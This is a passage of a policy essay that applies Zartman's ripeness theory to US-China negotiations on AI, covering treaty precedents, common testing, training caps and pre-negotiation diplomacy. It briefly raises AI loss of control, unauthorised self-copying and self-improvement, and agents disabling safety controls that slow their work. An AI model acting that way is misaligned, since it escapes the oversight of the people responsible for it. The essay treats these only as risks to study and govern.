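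In December 1997, a coalition led by Canada brought 122 governments to Ottawa to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty helped make the weapons disreputable, and many members destroyed their stocks, but it could not stop Russia from using landmines in Ukraine. Several of Russia's neighbours then decided to leave it. A middle-power ban on training frontier models would be weaker than the landmine treaty, because most of its members aren't training any.

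For a cap, the United States and China have to join first, or at least before it takes effect. Under the Montreal rule, a coalition could draft the treaty and ratify it early, with no duties until both countries had joined. The early members would give up very little, and Washington and Beijing would have a text available if a crisis changed their minds.

Common testing is different because a coalition could start it without the American or Chinese government. If the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and India required the same tests before a model could be sold to their public services, American and Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to run them. The tests would miss models that a company used only internally. They would also need to come from a group that neither power saw as its rival's creation. China Economic Review lists Kazakhstan in both the American and Chinese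 coalitions, but even that overlap may disappear if Washington sends its letter.

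## Where the comparison with war breaks down, and agreement without a stalemate

If ripeness theory is right, a coalition that drafts a treaty and waits for Washington and Beijing to join must wait until both are in a stalemate that hurts them. Zartman based that expectation on wars, and the AI race may lack some of the features of war that push enemies towards talks.

Ripeness theory is wrong about AI if governments negotiate seriously without ever feeling stuck. It could also be right but of little help in preventing a disaster, if governments refuse to negotiate until they feel stuck and that happens too late. Most objections to applying the theory to AI concern its usefulness, since they suggest that the ripe moment would come too late or not at all.

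### What a war provides that an AI race may not

In a war, pain builds up visibly. El Salvador had been at war for nearly a decade before its government and guerrillas concluded that neither could win. The AI race has so far produced lost sales, some break-ins and a lot of worry, and the worst harm might arrive without any comparable build-up. A defender of the theory can answer that its definition of a stalemate never required casualties. Zartman suspects that parties recognise a stalemate either early, while a dispute is mild and problem solving is fairly easy, or late, after a great deal of damage. But he knew of few if any studies of early settlements. An AI agreement would have to be an early settlement, which the theory allows for but with little evidence.

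A deadlock also has to last long enough for leaders to notice it. About 26 months passed between the Salvadoran guerrillas' offensive and the peace agreement. Developers who release a major model every six months would go through four rounds of releases in that time. If each round has a 30% chance of visibly changing who is ahead, or by how much, the chance that the balance looks the same after all four is only about 24%.

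Zartman accepts that a ripe moment can be brief, though a brief one helps only governments that are prepared for it. But a deadlock could also outlast individual models, because the contest can stay the same while the models change. American and Soviet engineers kept producing new missiles in the 1960s, yet both governments came to see that they could not escape retaliation. If a Chinese equivalent followed every new American model by seven months, year after year, leaders might eventually see a deadlock in AI too. So far the gap has varied too much for that, and a government content with a seven-month lead wouldn't consider it a deadlock anyway.

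The guerrillas who failed to take San Salvador could still negotiate afterwards, but the parties to an AI disaster might not be able to. If a government lost control of a system and nobody could stop it, the parties would learn the lesson too late to act on it. If one country won outright, the loser might wish it had made a deal, but would have little left to offer. A defender of Zartman's theory can reply that his catastrophes include those the parties only just avoided, such as the Cuban missile crisis. But nobody can ensure that the first serious AI failure will be a near miss. This objection hardly applies to cyberattacks and most accidents. It is the most serious objection for loss of control, because the event most likely to convince the parties that they need an agreement could also leave them unable to negotiate one.

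Bargaining is easier when the thing in dispute does not change. Zartman, in *Development of the Concepts of Negotiation and Mediation and Their Mechanisms*, gives the example of "security for territory", a formula from a 1967 UN Security Council resolution. It was the basis for Israeli withdrawal agreements in the mid-1970s, peace with Egypt in 1979 and, 26 years after the resolution, the Oslo agreement of 1993. A limit on computing power would not remain effective that long. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could stay under the limit and still build a model that would have needed eight times the limit on the day of signing.

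A partial answer may be to settle the formula first and the details later, as in Zartman's own account of negotiation. Two governments could agree to train only models that inspectors can show to be safe, and let a technical committee revise the numerical limit each year. Arms control negotiators had the same trouble with warheads in the 1970s, so AI looks like a harder case of a familiar problem.

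A ceasefire reduces deaths immediately, whereas the main benefit of a pause in AI training would be the absence of a disaster that might not have happened anyway. A pause would also delay useful things such as new medicines, and it would leave existing models in use, including open ones that criminals have downloaded. Ceasefires leave problems behind too, such as mines and refugees. Zartman separates an "agreeing formula", which only suspends the violence, from a "resolving formula", which deals with the dispute itself. A pause would be an agreeing formula. A resolving formula would have to explain how both countries could build stronger systems safely, and nobody has written one that both accept. Still, a pause would postpone the dangers of future models, which worry its supporters most.

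### The godchild of brinkmanship

Zartman doubted that his theory would help much with preventive diplomacy. He also saw a more uncomfortable consequence, that anyone who wants to ripen a conflict has to escalate it to a stalemate, escalate further until the stalemate hurts, and then persuade the parties that a catastrophe is coming. He called the ripe moment "the godchild of brinkmanship". In the earlier paper he had asked whether Romeo and Juliet really had to die before their families could make peace.

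Applied to AI, this recipe could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. An outsider following it would encourage Washington to tighten chip controls and Beijing to cut off minerals, and would make threats against data centres more believable. Both governments might respond by training models faster and testing them less.

In the earlier racing example, two confident governments came to prefer a deal once they believed the risk of catastrophe was 5% rather than 2%. Only their belief has to change, so if the true risk is already 5%, good evidence would have the same effect without endangering anyone. If the true risk is 2%, a negotiator could get the deal only by making the race more dangerous, which would add three percentage points of real risk, or by misleading both governments, who would have reason to feel cheated later.

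### Can an attractive offer replace a painful deadlock?

Zartman's alternative to a stalemate is the mutually enticing opportunity. A deal is in the zone of agreement if each side values it even slightly more than the status quo, but an enticing deal must be better by a wider margin. Leaders know roughly what the status quo is worth to them but have to guess what a deal would be worth, so the deal must be good enough to make up for the uncertainty.

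In his Proposition 6, Zartman holds that a mutually enticing opportunity is necessary but not sufficient for bringing talks to a successful conclusion. He would have liked such opportunities to be a second way of starting talks, and thought most of his colleagues would too. But his only examples were the Madrid talks and border disputes in which neighbours might prefer to develop the area together.

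The earlier paper says that in such an opening the parties are in a deadlock that is "a drag rather than a pain", and that there is usually a mediator, with whom each side can improve its relations by settling. This describes Madrid fairly well, since Syria was losing Soviet support and had good reason to want better relations with Washington, which organised the talks. But it fits AI badly, because no third country's friendship matters that much to both the United States and China.

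Zartman explains the shortage of examples with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. People tend to be cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid a loss. Experiments also suggest that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose a deal brings a government benefits worth 10 points and requires a concession worth 6. The government would gain 4, but if it counts the concession double, it sees a net loss of 2 and refuses.

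A simpler explanation may be that enticing opportunities are common in general and rare only among the cases that Zartman studied. Governments routinely sign agreements on trade, aviation and telecommunications because they expect to gain, and nobody classifies these as conflict resolution. A scholar who studies wars will find few disputes that were settled early because both sides expected to gain, since those disputes seldom became wars. If so, whether enticing opportunities could work for AI depends on whether governments treat it more like aviation or more like a war.

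Later writers have not settled the question. De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, lists an enticing opportunity as a separate reason to start negotiating, alongside a hurting stalemate and a looming catastrophe. *Rethinking ripeness* (2023) gives it a complementary role in bringing talks to a successful end, and calls for more study of opportunities, risk and cooperation. A research summary by the War Prevention Initiative applies Zartman's two conditions, stalemate and opportunity, to the failure of US secretary of state John Kerry's peace efforts. The charge of circularity applies here too, because it is easy to call a deal enticing once the parties have signed it. Zartman also concedes that his definition is soft and depends on judgement.

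### What could entice both Washington and Beijing?

Protection against criminals and terrorists is the most natural offer, since neither government wants these groups to have powerful models. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. The United States and China already cooperate against drug gangs. In September the White House welcomed Chinese export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to ABC News.

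Such cooperation is also fragile, as China showed when it suspended cooperation on drugs in August 2022 in response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Cooperation on AI adds the risk that a government that tells its rival about a software flaw, so that both can repair it, will also help the rival's hackers exploit it. Washington would probably also want China to restrict its strongest open models, and Chinese developers could lose customers abroad as a result. That concession may be getting easier for China, since MacCarthy reported in July that it was already moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

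Market access would give companies a stake in a deal. In MacCarthy's proposal, a neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model against those standards. Cloud companies and platforms such as Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only if it had passed the tests. China could run a similar system or rely on the American one. Chinese developers would keep their American customers, and American companies would keep the cheap models many of them already use.

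The gains would be uneven at first. China had approved no American models for use, and American developers officially barred Chinese users, who reached the models through proxies abroad. Some American politicians may also want to keep Chinese models out whether or not they are safe, as the United States does with Chinese electric cars. A safety test might miss a hidden weakness that a developer had planted. Beijing cares most about the market for advanced chips, which the Americans kept out of the September talks, according to Stanciuc.

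Shared safety research should be attractive in principle, because a better way of controlling AI agents would help both countries and neither would lose if the other had it. But researchers can publish most such results without a treaty, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it a better weapon. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials see a different inducement, which is that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This might persuade an American sceptic, but Beijing could read the same argument and conclude that the talks were a way of spying on it.

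Prestige is easy to offer, but leaders get most of it on the day of the announcement, whether or not anyone complies later. It is therefore a better incentive for making declarations than for accepting limits.

These benefits may not persuade governments to accept a strict limit, because governments can get most of them from a modest agreement. In the table of hypothetical scores at the start, the state ahead valued no deal at 60, common testing at 66 and a training cap at 55. Suppose its rival offers market access worth 10 points, but only together with the cap. The cap is then worth 65, which is more than no deal but still less than common testing. The rival could threaten to refuse common testing unless it also got the cap, but common testing would raise the rival's own score from 40 to 52, so the threat isn't very believable. The benefits therefore seem likely to bring the two countries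 to agree on common testing, but a stricter agreement would require something else.

### Three treaties that came before the worst harm

During the Cold War, governments signed several treaties to prevent things that had not yet happened, or had happened only on a limited scale.

| | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members gave up | Military bases, weapons tests and new territorial claims | Nuclear weapons in orbit, and claims to the Moon | Developing, making and keeping biological weapons |
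| Value at the time | Low for the superpowers, higher for countries with claims | Low, because missiles on the ground did the job better | Low for Washington, apparently higher for Moscow |
| Means of checking | Inspections anywhere, at any time | None for satellites in orbit | None beyond consultations and complaints to the UN Security Council |
| Result | No military bases or weapons tests | No known nuclear weapon in orbit | A very large secret Soviet programme |

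The Antarctic Treaty is the best example of an enticing opportunity. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party, but nobody was suffering much from the dispute. Scientists from twelve countries had just worked together there during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and their governments wanted the work to continue. The treaty let each country keep its legal position on existing claims and forbade new claims.

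The Soviet Union had resisted inspections at home for years, but it accepted unlimited inspections in Antarctica, where it had almost nothing to hide. We would expect this from Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections. A joint laboratory in Singapore for testing models might be acceptable for the same reason, since it would contain no national secrets.

Before the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, an American nuclear test had already damaged several satellites in 1962, and the UN General Assembly had called on states in 1963 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The treaty banned something that neither superpower badly wanted, because a bomb in orbit is harder to control than a missile in a silo. The Soviet Union still tested a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full orbit, but the US government decided that these tests did not break the treaty. In 2024 the US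 government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied, so putting nuclear weapons in orbit may be becoming more attractive.

By 1972 the United States had little left to concede on biological weapons. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attacks and partly because cheap biological weapons would help weaker countries most. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

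Genetic engineering began to develop just after governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders that it could produce new weapons. Complying with the ban now meant giving up much more than it had seemed to at signing, and nobody could inspect the laboratories. An unverified limit on AI could fail in the same way if a new training method suddenly made the forbidden system more useful.

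So these treaties mostly bound the superpowers where they were giving up little, and where they were giving up more, one of them cheated. A more demanding proposal failed in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control but would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later. A cap on frontier training is more like the 1946 proposal than like a ban on bases in Antarctica, because both governments value what they would be giving up.

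The treaties are still useful precedents for narrower limits. A weapon is easier to ban before armies have built careers and factories around it, and a ban can quickly become harder to accept. Of the red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024, a ban on AI systems copying themselves without authorisation would still place little burden on most developers. A ban on unapproved self-improvement would probably be much more of a burden now than in 2024, because developers now use AI to help build its successors. Governments that want bans that are easy to accept should presumably sign them soon, and add some means of checking compliance before anyone has a reason to cheat.

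### What to do before the moment is ripe

Chester Crocker, who spent years waiting for a ripe moment in southern Africa, insisted that an unripe conflict was no reason to walk away. A diplomat could still identify the obstacles and manage the problem. Zartman divides this work into positioning (preparing to use a ripe moment) and ripening (trying to bring one about).

Crocker's main advice on positioning was to be present and available. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, make a similar case for AI. The suggestions that Zartman collects from Crocker and others translate into fairly ordinary tasks:

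- Agree on how to record an agreement. After the mismatched accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen meetings, officials could decide that any further AI commitment will appear as one text in both languages.
- Make the incident channel hard to do without. If the two offices exchanged test messages every month, the people at both ends would know one another before they had bad news to deliver.
- Write down principles before numbers. The rule on nuclear weapons is one building block. A promise not to release a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons could be another, with the tests to follow later.
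- Separate out disputes that nobody can resolve yet. Leaving chips out of the AI talks does this, although it also removes the thing China most wants to discuss.
- Establish that the other side returns concessions. A government that reported one of its own incidents first could ask for a similar report within three months.
- Prepare supporters at home. American officials could show a draft to senators, generals and AI developers while it is still easy to change, and Chinese officials could do the same with their own ministries and armed forces.

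Third countries can position themselves too. Singapore, for example, could draft a definition of a serious incident and leave it loose enough for both powers to change. This would follow Crocker's advice to offer fresh ideas without getting caught up in details.

Ripening requires more care. It can work by persuasion, as when Henry Kissinger stressed to the parties in the Middle East that they had no real alternative to a settlement. For AI, engineers in both countries could run the same experiment on their own agents, such as testing whether the agents disable safety controls that slow their work, and then compare results without exchanging the models. If both results were alarming, they would be hard to dismiss as foreign propaganda. Reassuring results would also be useful. Zartman calls ripening by force delicate and dangerous even in wars, and there is little reason to try it with AI.

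### When "not ripe" becomes an excuse

Louis Kriesberg and Stuart Thorson's 1991 book on the timing of peace efforts warned that people could use the idea of ripeness to justify doing nothing. Zartman (2001), in *The Timing of Peace Initiatives*, agrees that unripeness does not excuse inaction, and says that if only one party feels hurt, it should start ripening or positioning on its own.

The excuse is tempting because acting on it can make it true. If Washington decides that Beijing isn't ready and makes no offer, Beijing sees no willingness in Washington and makes no offer either. Each can then cite the other's silence as proof that it was right.

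Waiting is sometimes sensible. Marrack Goulding, a senior UN official, argued in 1997 that an overburdened organisation should choose conflicts where its effort was likely to produce results. A badly prepared meeting can also do harm, because opponents of talks can cite its failure. But two large governments can easily spare a few officials to define an incident or plan a test. In November, according to The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026), Bessent warned that Americans should "harbour no illusions" about their differences with China, and he proposed cooperation in the same speech.

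An official who says the time is not ripe should therefore say which agreement they mean, what would change that judgement, and what the government is doing in the meantime. The official might be able to defend refusing to negotiate a training cap in 2026, given how little inspectors could verify, but would find it much harder to explain why nobody had yet agreed on what an incident report should contain.
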